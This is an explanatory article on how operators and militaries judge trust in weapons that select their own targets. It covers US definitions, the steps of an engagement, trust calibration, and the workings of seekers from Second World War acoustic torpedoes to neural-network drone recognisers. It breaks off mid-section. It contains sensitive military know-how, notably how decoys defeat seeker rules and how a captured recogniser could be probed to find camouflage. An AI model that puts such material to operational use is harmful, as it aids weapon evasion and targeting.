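# Trust in weapons that select their own targets: how operators and militaries judge whether the right target will be hit

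## What does it mean to trust a weapon that selects its own target?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One common kind is the loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it flies a search pattern until its sensors detect something that fits a stored description, such as an enemy radar. It then dives into the target. Many warships and air-defence batteries also have automatic modes, in which a computer identifies incoming missiles and fires at them while the crew watches.

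An operator who launches a loitering munition that selects its own target knows roughly what it will look for and where, but not which object it will hit. Before the weapon has sensed anything, the operator must therefore judge whether it will hit the right object, based on test results, training, hearsay and what happened last time. Researchers study this judgement as trust. An operator who trusts the weapon too much may kill people nobody meant to attack, while one who trusts it too little leaves it unused and loses any protection it would have given.

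### Who selects the target

Much of the debate takes its definitions from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what the operator does. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ..." "Select" here means only that the weapon's software identifies a particular object or group of objects as the thing to attack, without implying intention or understanding.

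An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed to let the operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot air defences are examples. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defensive systems. Militaries want them because a salvo of missiles leaves no time for a person to approve each shot.

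A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank objects and steer itself to impact, as long as a person chose the target or group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the category "any tank of this model" does not, so a weapon that goes out to look for any tank of that model is autonomous.

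A homing missile that locks on after launch can be classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. A fighter pilot might fire one at an aircraft too far away to see. The missile flies to a point in the sky, where its seeker (the sensor and processor that find and track a target) switches on and searches for anything that meets its parameters. The missile holds no data about the particular aircraft the pilot intended to hit. The department still classes it as semi-autonomous, because the pilot's tactics and procedures should ensure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker switches on. If the pilot fired the same missile into a wide stretch of sky on the chance that a target would appear, it would be an autonomous weapon.

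So the category depends on how a weapon is used as well as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. These can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but operators have a human make the final decision on each attack. The article also tests the definition with a harder example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human selected the formation, but it no longer exists as a group, and the directive is unclear about whether the swarm should now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

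Other writers describe a decision loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The match is inexact, since the directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Neither set of terms depends on how technically sophisticated the weapon is, so a simple device that homes on any radar signal can be autonomous and a very advanced guided missile can be semi-autonomous.

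None of this binds anyone outside the US military. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the Congressional Research Service reports that international forums still have no agreed definition. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The American definitions may also change, because the White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026.

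Weapons that select their own targets were rare for a long time. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found only one loitering munition in service that did so, Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radars. That count is out of date. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

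### From release to impact

A crew might send a loitering munition to destroy radars. The engagement has seven steps, and the operator can do less to change the result as it proceeds.

1. **Setting the task.** The crew fixes the search area, the time window and the class of target. Everything is still open: they can shrink the area, wait for better information or decide not to launch.
2. **Release.** After this moment the operator no longer chooses the individual target. How much control survives depends mainly on the radio link. Operators can retarget the Block IV version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, for instance, while nobody can recall a "fire and forget" weapon.
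3. **Search.** The munition flies its pattern. With a link, an operator can redirect it or call it off. Without one, the only restraints are the limits that the crew loaded beforehand. The directive requires that a weapon unable to finish its engagement within the intended time and area either break off or get further input from the operator.
4. **Detection.** Something in the sensor's readings stands out from the background. The operator has no influence on this and, without a link, no knowledge of it.
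5. **Classification.** Software compares the object with stored or learned descriptions and assigns it to a class, often with a confidence score, a number that the program attaches to its own answer. If it takes a weather radar for a military one, an operator without a link cannot correct it.
6. **Decision rule.** The software runs through its conditions. Is this class on the target list? Is the score above the minimum? Is the object inside the area, and is there time left? If every answer is yes, the attack begins. A supervisor with a working link could still veto it. Otherwise the operator's only contribution at this point is the settings from step 1.
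7. **Attack.** The munition dives. A supervisor can abort only if the link holds and there are enough seconds to notice that something is wrong.

Human supervision gives limited protection in fast defensive systems. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the people watching may be unable to stop a first wrong engagement and may only manage to shut the system down before the next. Cruise missiles pose a different problem. They can take several hours to arrive, so the person who launches one relies on the nature of the target and a general idea of who is likely to be nearby. With a loitering munition, that person is also unsure which object the weapon will find.

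Under US policy, most of the human judgement may come before the weapon is released. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can make all of those decisions before release, so their soundness depends heavily on whether the commander understands the weapon correctly.

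### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

At steps 5 and 6, the software in effect classifies each object as a target or not a target. Because the object either is or is not a target of the specified class, there are four possible outcomes, and the harm from them falls on different people.

| Outcome | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | The weapon accepts a real target | The enemy, and anyone close to the target |
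| Miss | The weapon passes over a real target | The operator's own side, because the target survives and can still do harm |
| False alarm | The weapon accepts something that is not a target | Whoever is in or near the object, such as civilians or friendly troops, and later the people who must answer for the attack |
| Correct rejection | The weapon leaves a non-target alone | Nobody, apart from the search time spent |

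For a given sensor and program, a higher minimum score generally means fewer false alarms but more misses. Raising the minimum therefore tends to shift risk from, say, a family driving past a radar-guided battery to the unit that the battery is firing on. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its directive, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon can't satisfy that definition simply by never attacking.

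An operator needs to know more than whether the weapon recognises its targets, because a correct detection can still lead to a wrong engagement, meaning an attack on something the operator did not intend to attack. If the target class is a certain model of tank and a friendly unit drives the same model, the weapon could classify the friendly tank correctly and destroy it. The weapon could also correctly identify a radar but hit a crowd that has gathered beside it since the crew planned the mission. The directive's term "unintended engagement" covers both cases, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

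### Selecting a target and recommending one

Armed forces also use software that searches images or intercepted signals and suggests targets. A person then decides whether to attack, perhaps with an ordinary weapon. News coverage often confuses this software with weapons that select their own targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official who said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same report covers a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, which describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. The distinction between suggesting and selecting targets matches official policy for now, but the doctrine's drafters evidently expect it to become less clear.

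An officer who receives a targeting recommendation can look at the image, compare it with other reports, ask a colleague, and reject the recommendation. The typical danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person who releases an autonomous weapon has no output to check, because the weapon has not yet found anything. Their trust has to rest on checks of the weapon in general and of the area it is about to enter.

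Most of the published evidence concerns systems that make recommendations to a person, or more ordinary automation. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reviewed research on trust between soldiers and machines and found that much of it dealt with automated systems or traditional expert systems (programs that apply stored rules), with notably less on autonomous systems or AI. It also found few US military research programmes that studied trust directly, because the defence research community preferred to engineer qualities such as reliability and transparency into the machine. Findings about people who accept or overrule a computer's advice may also apply to people who launch a weapon, but each such application needs its own justification.

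### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Nobody would need to trust a weapon if they were certain what it would hit, or if hitting the wrong target had no consequences.

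Trust on this account is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, seen in whether the operator releases the weapon, holds it back or overrides it. The two often go together, but Lee and See list several other influences on reliance, including workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. A crew may also launch a munition they distrust because a commander ordered them to or because they have nothing else left to fire. The number of launches is therefore a poor measure of operators' trust.

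Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's ability and makes misuse more likely. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of that ability and leads people to leave a capable machine unused. More trust is therefore not better in itself, and a training course that raises confidence in a poor weapon does harm.

Lee and See add two refinements that suit weapons well. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in ability. An operator who is almost as confident in a weapon that finds five radars in ten as in one that finds nine has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the operator trusts the right parts of the machine at the right times. A munition may navigate well but classify targets badly, or classify them well over open desert but badly over a town full of traffic, so an operator with a single level of trust in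 the whole system will misjudge it for some tasks or settings.

They also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator might know that a munition hit its targets in trials, that it matches radar signals against a library, and that its makers meant it for military radars in open country. Each piece of knowledge can correct the others, so good trial results are weaker grounds for trust if the operator also knows that the makers didn't design the munition for towns.

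Measuring trust is easier than measuring calibration. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment, after showing them short videos of the technology. They suggest that people who say they trust a system completely may be overtrusting it. Complete trust is a sensible warning sign, but a questionnaire measures only how much people trust the system. Measuring calibration also requires knowing how well the system performs in the conditions at hand, which is usually harder to measure for a weapon.

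### Why a release teaches so little

People normally adjust their trust in a machine through use. Lee and See describe trust as dependent on history, changing as the user sees the machine work or fail. One of their examples of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The crew had a full day in which checking the ship's position could have exposed the fault and prevented the grounding.

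The operator of an autonomous munition makes a single decision to release it, and often cannot reverse that decision. The munition destroys its own sensor along with the target, so unless it transmitted pictures on the way, nobody can see what it detected or how it classified the object. The operator may learn the result hours later from another aircraft or from the enemy, or may never learn it.

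The feedback that does arrive is also lopsided, because an explosion is visible from a distance but a correct decision not to attack leaves no trace. From the launch site, a munition that found nothing because the area was empty looks the same as one that flew past three radars. If the crew hears only that something burned, it can mistake a strike on the wrong object for a success. An operator could launch ten of these weapons and grow more confident in them while learning little about how reliably they select targets.

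How bad this is depends on the unit. A drone company that launches munitions every day and films each impact with a second drone will learn much faster than a ship's crew who may fire in combat only once in their careers. Lee and See wrote about automation in general, so applying their account to weapons is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

When people have little direct experience of something, they base their trust on other sources. Lee and See note that first impressions come from similar situations, reputation and even gossip, and that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, an operator who has never seen the weapon attack anything depends on the people who tested it, approved it and wrote the manual. The operator's trust can still be well calibrated, provided the testers measured the right things and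 someone passed on the bad results as well as the good.

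## How does a released weapon choose a target, and how have its sensors changed?

Every seeker applies a test to what its sensor picks up, and the weapon attacks an object that passes. In a 1943 torpedo, the test was which side the noise was louder on. In a small drone in 2026, it may be a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. An operator could work out beforehand how the torpedo would behave in most situations, but nobody can fully do that for the network. However, the network can tell a tank from a bus, while the torpedo could not tell a German submarine from a British aircraft carrier.

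### Torpedoes that steered towards noise

A ship's propeller makes noise mainly through cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles around its blades. During the Second World War, German and American engineers built torpedoes that steered towards this noise, and both kinds entered combat in 1943. U-boats fired the German Zaunkönig (Wren) at convoy escorts. Scharre and Horowitz write that it ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones, or underwater microphones, and used their signals to steer towards the propeller. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the torpedo's designers tuned it to noise of around 24.5 kilohertz, which matched an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots.

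Aircraft dropped the American Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed FIDO, to attack submarines. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of American homing torpedoes from 1940 to 1946, explains how it steered. FIDO had four hydrophones around its middle, facing left, right, up and down. The torpedo's body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine to the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand hydrophone. A circuit subtracted the left and right signals and turned the rudder towards the stronger side, in proportion to the difference. A second circuit did the same for up and down. The torpedo ran at a fixed depth until a strong enough sound arrived.

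Any loud propeller passed this test, including those of the ships that FIDO was supposed to protect, so the engineers added a depth limit. If the torpedo rose above about 40 feet, the depth control took over again and kept it below the hulls of surface ships. The limit did not make FIDO any better at recognising a submarine, and it meant that FIDO could no longer hit one on the surface. The Mark 27, a version that American submarines fired at escorts, could not dive below a set depth, which kept it from attacking the submarine that had launched it.

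The airmen had to trust the depth control and their own knowledge of what else was in the water. Their commanders evidently had doubts about both. The Naval Submarine League reports that Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships, but that incidents still occurred, including one in which a torpedo chased the carrier HMS Biter.

The Wren, which the Allies had to defeat, had a steering rule simple enough to calculate with, as FIDO did. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis of the effort to defeat it, assumes that the torpedo compared the signals from its two sides and put the rudder hard over towards the louder side when the difference reached about 3 decibels. Suppose, using numbers from its worked example, that a ship to starboard gives 2 decibels in the starboard channel and −12 in the port channel. The torpedo turns to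 starboard, towards the ship. Then a source 10 decibels louder than the ship starts up to port, which alone would give 8 decibels in the port channel and −3 in the starboard channel. Voltages from two sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the totals are about 8.0 decibels to port and 3.2 to starboard. Port now leads by nearly 5 decibels, and the torpedo turns away from the ship. By the end of 1943, Allied escorts had equipment to tow one or two noisemakers about 200 yards behind them to divert torpedoes in this way.

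The calculation was only as accurate as the analysts' understanding of the torpedo. The British thought it could barely detect sounds from behind and wanted two noisemakers side by side. The Americans assumed that it picked up sound equally from all directions, partly because prisoners had given false information about where the hydrophones were, and concluded that one noisemaker was enough. A simple targeting rule also helps the enemy as much as the owner. The Germans had to build an improved Wren, which the British decoy influenced less, according to NavWeaps.

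Neither side could easily check its beliefs against results. After the first large attack with the Wren, in September 1943, the Germans claimed in an order that they had sunk 12 escorts, but they had sunk three. Allied analysts usually detected only the torpedoes that hit, so they could not count those that a noisemaker had drawn away.

Torpedoes that sent out sound pulses and steered by the echo faced a different sort of false target. The sea surface, the sea bed and the water itself all reflect sound, and without special measures such a torpedo would often have homed on these reflections. The designers of the American Mark 22, which never reached production, shut off the receiver for 40 milliseconds after each pulse. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so this removed every echo from within roughly 30 metres, including echoes from real ships. The designers also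 made the amplifier's gain rise after each pulse, because the reflections die out quickly.

### Radar seekers and the search box

A radar seeker transmits pulses and measures the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, the antenna gives its direction, and the strength of the echo gives a rough idea of its size. The returning power is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance and σ, the radar cross-section, measures how much the object reflects. The same ship at half the distance therefore returns 16 times the power, so the processor has to correct for distance before it compares the echo with the limits the designers set. Those limits can exclude a fishing boat, but not a tanker, whose echo may be as large as a cruiser's.

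With early anti-ship missiles, hitting the right target depended in large part on choosing where and when to switch on the radar. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon* describes an American missile that flies low over the sea and activates its radar at a preset distance from the target's expected position. If the crew sets a short distance, they need to know more precisely where the target is, but enemy jamming and decoys have less chance to work. They can instead launch the missile along a bearing, in the general direction of the target. The Federation of American Scientists' *AGM-84 Harpoon* says the missile was designed to sink warships in the open ocean. A crude test of size may be good enough in empty water, but in a shipping lane it would accept many of the ships.

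Longer range made it harder to keep the box clear of other ships. The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk had a radar seeker much like Harpoon's, and *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* gives its range as 460 kilometres and its speed as 880 kilometres an hour. A shot at full range took about 31 minutes. A ship moving at 30 knots covers 29 kilometres in that time, so when the missile arrived, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres. The missile flew a serpentine path through this area, searching for enemy radar emissions with a passive receiver and using its own radar to lock on. The officer who fired it had to trust that no other large ship had entered the area in the meantime, which was one reason commanders were wary of using it at long range.

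In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine aircraft fired Exocets, French anti-ship missiles with radar seekers, at a group of British warships. The ships fired chaff, clouds of metallised strips that reflect radar strongly. A defence minister later told Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying military supplies, at the edge of their search box (Hansard, 1983).

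Nothing in this account suggests that the seekers malfunctioned. They lost or never found a warship's echo, then accepted another echo that met their conditions. It's unclear whether the Argentines would have considered the *Atlantic Conveyor* a wrong target, because the minister said only that they had fired at the group. They could hardly have known in advance that the missiles would hit her.

### Weapons that home on other radars

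Different models of radar transmit in different patterns, and an anti-radar seeker uses these patterns to choose its target. The seeker transmits nothing. It measures the frequency of the signal, the length of each pulse and the interval between pulses, and compares these with a signature library, a stored list of patterns from known radars. A signal matches an entry in the library if every measurement falls within that entry's limits. To give an example with invented numbers, one entry might accept frequencies between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz, pulses of one to two microseconds, and 300 to 400 pulses a second.

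Israel's Harpy works on this general principle. Scharre and Horowitz say only that it dives into any radar that meets its criteria, and militaries keep the contents of such libraries secret. Matching signals to a library is a much narrower test than accepting any noisy propeller or large echo. A weather radar and an air-defence radar may transmit at the same strength, but usually in different patterns.

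Switching off a radar protects its crew fairly well against the HARM, an American missile that homes on a radar the aircrew has already found. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, whereas a Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours. A crew that keeps its radar off for that long can't use it to defend anything, so the Harpy can be useful even if it destroys no radars. But its long flight also gives it far more time to come across radars that the people who launched it didn't know about.

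Whoever releases a Harpy depends heavily on the people who compiled its library. If the enemy has changed a radar's transmissions since the last update, the weapon may not attack it. Even a perfect match doesn't show who owns the radar. Many warships, for example, carry the same navigation radar as merchant ships. An operator who knows which patterns are in the library can at least ask who else in the area uses those radars.

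### Matching a shape

Two kinds of sensor let small missiles detect an object's shape, which neither the strength of an echo nor the pattern of a transmission reveals. Millimetre-wave radar has a wavelength short enough for a small antenna to form a narrow beam. Imaging infrared is a heat camera that shows a warm engine or exhaust against cooler metal.

A radar's bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in its signal, determines how much detail it can resolve along the line of sight. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 500 megahertz gives a resolution of 30 centimetres. A seven-metre tank seen end-on covers about 23 steps of that size, each with its own echo strength, whereas an older seeker would have received a single combined echo. Chaff can return as much power as a vehicle, but it is unlikely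 to reproduce the same sequence of peaks and gaps.

The processor compares the measured profile or picture with stored models. A common method is correlation, in which the program lays a model over the image, multiplies the two point by point, adds up the products and scales the total so that a perfect match gives 1. It repeats this with different models, positions and sizes, and accepts the best match if its score exceeds a minimum. Brimstone, a British missile with a millimetre-wave seeker, can search an area for armoured vehicles by comparing echoes with stored signatures. Later versions added a laser mode that lets a person pick the target.

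Correlation entered service earlier in a safer role, navigation. The conventional land-attack Tomahawk of 1986 photographed the ground below it and compared the pictures with reference images on board, which brought it to within about 10 metres of its aim point. A planner had already chosen a particular building at known coordinates, and the missile used the comparison only to find its own position. An error could send it off course and into a neighbouring building, but could not make it choose another kind of target. A weapon that searches an area for any tank does similar calculations but requires a different kind of trust, because its stored image represents a whole class of objects instead of one place.

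A class of target is hard to cover with stored pictures. Even from a fixed angle above, a tank's outline changes every few degrees as the viewer moves around it. Storing a picture for every 5 degrees takes 72 pictures, and allowing for 12 turret directions raises the total to 864. Those cover only one type of tank, with no mud, branches or baggage on it. Engineers can reduce the number by using more sophisticated models, including three-dimensional ones. LOCAAS, an experimental American munition, scanned the ground with a laser to measure the shapes of vehicles in three dimensions, but the United States never deployed it.

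A crew that releases a shape-matching weapon assumes that enemy vehicles will look much like its stored models. If they don't, the weapon will probably miss them. False alarms occur when the minimum score for a match is low enough that something of similar proportions, such as a lorry with a long load, can pass. Testers can find many of these lookalikes by comparing the stored models with measurements of other vehicles, if they think to include the right ones.

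### Several sensors in one missile

Recent anti-ship missiles combine these methods. Lockheed Martin's LRASM, a stealthy American missile, has a passive receiver that detects ships' radar transmissions from a distance and an infrared camera for the final approach. To fool both sensors, a decoy would have to imitate a warship's radar and also look like a warship to the camera. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* describes a similar plan from about 2014 for the Tomahawk. Raytheon, the manufacturer, was testing a receiver for enemy emissions, planned to add an active radar, and was considering an infrared camera. Cameras are popular because, unlike radar, they don't reveal the missile's position by transmitting.

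A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms, but it also makes a missile reject more real targets. Suppose each of two sensors accepts 1 non-target in 20 and 18 real targets in 20. If the missile attacks only when both agree, and their errors are unrelated, it accepts only 1 non-target in 400, but the real targets it accepts fall from 90 in 100 to 81. The designers could lower both sensors' minimum scores to recover the lost targets, but this would undo some of the reduction in false alarms.

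The assumption that the errors are unrelated is important. A merchant ship with a naval-type radar might pass the receiver's test, and the camera would then provide a real second check. In fog, the camera may contribute almost nothing, and the missile either breaks off the attack or relies on the receiver alone. The crew needs to know which it will do, because they may expect two independent checks and get only one.

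Outsiders usually can't find out how a released weapon chooses its target. The Navy has been fitting a new anti-ship seeker to existing Tomahawks, and Defense Industry Daily lists an order for 42 of them in August 2023, but details of the seeker are not available, according to the Tomahawk reference page. The secrecy makes sense, since an enemy who knew how the missile weighted its sensor readings could design a decoy to fool it. But people outside the programme, and probably many of the sailors who would fire the missile, therefore have to judge it by its reputation and test results.

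### From camera image to attack

Small drones carry cheap cameras and processors, and their makers have generally turned to neural networks to recognise objects in the images. Engineers train a network on pictures in which people have drawn labelled boxes around tanks and trucks. For each picture, a program measures how far the network's answer was from the labels, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the engineers fix the weights and load them into the drone.

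In flight, a drone that searches for a class of object goes through six steps many times a second.

1. The camera supplies an image, which is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million of them, three per pixel.
2. The network produces candidate boxes. It computes weighted sums over small patches of the image, then over the results, and so on through many layers. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger arrangements such as a row of wheels. One common design lays three grids over the image, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and proposes a box for each cell. That makes 8,400 boxes, nearly all of them around nothing of interest.
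3. Each box receives class scores. In one standard method the network assigns a raw number z to every class and converts it into a score by dividing e^z for that class by the sum of e^z over all classes. Raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "background" become scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The formula makes the scores add up to 1 (apart from rounding), but it doesn't guarantee that answers scored 0.84 are right 84% of the time.
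4. The program applies a threshold. It discards boxes that score below a minimum, say 0.8, and where several boxes cover the same vehicle it keeps the best.
5. A tracker links the surviving boxes from one frame to the next and predicts where each will appear. The software may require, for example, that an object scores as a tank in 8 of 10 frames. This removes brief flickers. It helps much less when the object simply resembles a tank, because successive frames are nearly the same picture and the error recurs in all of them.
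6. If the class is on the target list and the drone is within its permitted area and time, the guidance software steers to hold the box at the centre of the image until impact. Close in, the vehicle overflows the frame and the recogniser may no longer work, which leaves the tracker to hold the aim.

Many drones need only the last two steps. The pilot flies by video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and the tracker follows it through the final stretch, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. A drone used this way is semi-autonomous. The pilot has to trust the tracker not to switch from the marked truck to an ambulance that passes in front of it, but this takes much less trust than relying on a recogniser to identify a truck.

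Evidence about how far drones have moved from the first use to the second is patchy. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. It also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. It says Russia's V2U has come closest, but it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

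The statements are consistent if the V2U can choose and attack a target alone but can't plan a whole mission. It would still be an autonomous weapon, because that term requires far less than the paper's standard, so even Harpy, which does no planning, qualifies.

Militaries have practical reasons to give drones more autonomy. CSIS estimates that one strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. Almost all current drones also depend on a continuous radio link. A drone that searches by itself needs fewer people and keeps working when the enemy jams the link, so commanders may let it choose targets before they have much confidence in its ability to recognise them.

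The sensors behind that choice need not be on the drone. Ukraine's Delta software combines pictures from reconnaissance drones and commercial satellites with data from acoustic detectors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. CSIS expects such software to select targets without an operator soon, and wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it. The forecast comes from a paper that argues for more autonomy, and Delta's users still choose the targets today. If the forecast is right, crews will have to judge the software's sources as well as the weapon's seeker. A drone's camera could correctly find the vehicle at a reported position even though someone had misidentified it earlier.

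### Stated rules and learned rules

An engineer could write FIDO's rule in one sentence: steer towards the louder side, but stay below 40 feet. Harpy's would need perhaps a page of limits for each radar in its library. Another engineer could read either rule and work out on paper whether any given signal would satisfy it.

A neural network has a rule too, in the sense that its weights determine its answer to every image. Engineers can calculate the score for any picture they have, but they can't translate the weights into a description of the objects that will pass. The network learns to recognize tanks from training pictures, not from a written description. It may respond to turrets, but it may also respond to churned mud if most of the tanks in those pictures stood in mud and most of the trucks stood on roads. Researchers can estimate which parts of an image influenced its score, and this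 can expose such a mistake in the pictures they examine, but it doesn't give them a complete rule for other pictures.

Testers cannot try every possible image. An image consists of 1.2 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has nearly three million digits. By contrast, a library entry with three measured quantities has six limits, and a tester can try signals just inside and just outside each one.

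Repairs differ as well. If a library entry wrongly accepts a civilian radar, an engineer can narrow that entry without changing the others. When a network wrongly accepts a combine harvester, engineers usually add pictures of harvesters to the training data and train it again. Retraining may change any of the network's weights, so the new version can make errors on objects that the old one classified correctly, and the engineers have to repeat their earlier tests.

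This contrast is only partial, because a stated rule describes signals, and the operator still has to work out which things in the world produce them. The Exocet's makers knew its rule, but the rule still led the missiles to a container ship. A system with thousands of stored shapes and dozens of adjustable limits can also be very hard to predict, even though people wrote every part of it. A drone with a learned recogniser can still have strict, readable limits, such as a boundary on the map and a time after which it must not attack. Like FIDO's ceiling, these limits make the weapon safer without making it better at recognising targets.

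Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including where it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does. Operators can't correct a weapon without a radio link after launch, so they must rely on prediction. Scharre argues that they may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons by using them only in limited, controlled settings, but that the limits of more complex ones are harder to know. Hardly any such weapons existed when he was writing, so he based his argument on how complex systems behave in general. The history of seekers supports it in part, since Allied airmen knew what FIDO would do near a friendly ship and didn't drop it there.

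### Old errors and new ones

Better discrimination removes errors. A current imaging seeker would probably reject the chaff of 1982, which produced a radar echo like a ship's but didn't have a ship's shape. A towed noisemaker, little more than a pair of steel bars knocking together, could draw away an acoustic torpedo. A decoy for a seeker that checks heat, shape and radar transmissions has to imitate all three at once, which makes it much more expensive. An operator with such a weapon has good reason to worry less about crude decoys.

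The *Atlantic Conveyor* is a harder case. A container ship looks nothing like an aircraft carrier in a library of clean models, but the British had converted her for the war, stacking containers along the sides of the deck to shelter the aircraft and adding a landing pad near the bow. A weapon that compared her with stored shapes might have found no good match and flown on. A neural network trained on ordinary merchant ships and warships would also have given her a score, but nobody could have known what score without testing the network on pictures of her or of something very similar.

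Wars produce many objects that are missing from a recogniser's training pictures. Crews in Ukraine have welded metal cages and sheets over their tanks to protect them from drones, and some now look more like moving sheds. A recogniser trained on pictures from before the war may miss them. If engineers add caged tanks to the training pictures, the recogniser may also rate a real shed or a farm trailer with a metal roof as more likely to be a tank. A person who saw the trailer behind a tractor would usually recognise it. Scharre calls the machine's weakness brittleness, meaning that a system may do better than people in normal conditions but fail badly when it meets something outside the bounds of its programming.

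Operators therefore need different precautions for a weapon with a learned recogniser. They could keep FIDO or Harpy away from a known danger, such as friendly ships nearby or a neutral country's radar of the same model, but they often don't know which objects a learned recogniser might mistake for targets. They can still choose an area with few civilians, which protects people however the network classifies a farm trailer. This may be the most useful precaution left, though it's least available in towns, where good discrimination would matter most.

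A neural network that makes one strange error in a thousand may still harm far fewer people than an older radar seeker that accepts every large ship. Which weapon is safer depends on how often the operator can avoid the radar seeker's known errors. In an empty ocean, the operator might avoid them nearly every time. Among merchant ships, the operator could avoid most of them only by not firing, so the neural network could well be the safer choice there.

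An enemy may find the network's strange errors before the drone's owner does. To defeat the Wren, Allied analysts had to work out how it steered, and false information from prisoners misled them for a while. Someone who captures a drone with its software intact does not need to understand the network. They can run thousands of altered pictures through it and cover their vehicles with whichever paint scheme or net lowers the score most. The drone's owner could run the same tests beforehand and retrain the network, but would have to guess which disguises the enemy might try.

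Software errors also repeat across a whole stock of weapons. FIDO's engineers had trouble balancing the amplifiers for its left and right hydrophones, but a fault like that could vary from one torpedo to the next. Drones loaded with identical network weights all make the same errors. If ten of them pass the same caged tank in the same light, they will probably all classify it correctly or all misclassify it, so an operator learns little more from ten results than from one. Scharre warns that many autonomous weapons of one type could fail at the same time, perhaps against their own side. An error in a signature library also repeats across weapons, but someone can find the faulty entry by reading the library.

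## What does an accuracy figure say about the next shot?

A manufacturer might tell a drone crew that its recogniser is 90% accurate, but the share of the crew's attacks that hit the right kind of object can be far from 90%. To estimate that share, the crew also needs to know how often the recogniser accepts things that aren't targets, and how many of those things are in the search area.

### From a test result to an attack

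Testers can measure the detection rate, d, which is the share of real targets that the weapon accepts, and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of non-targets that it accepts. The base rate, p, is the share of real targets among the objects the weapon will examine. It depends on where and when the weapon is used, so testers cannot measure it by testing the weapon.

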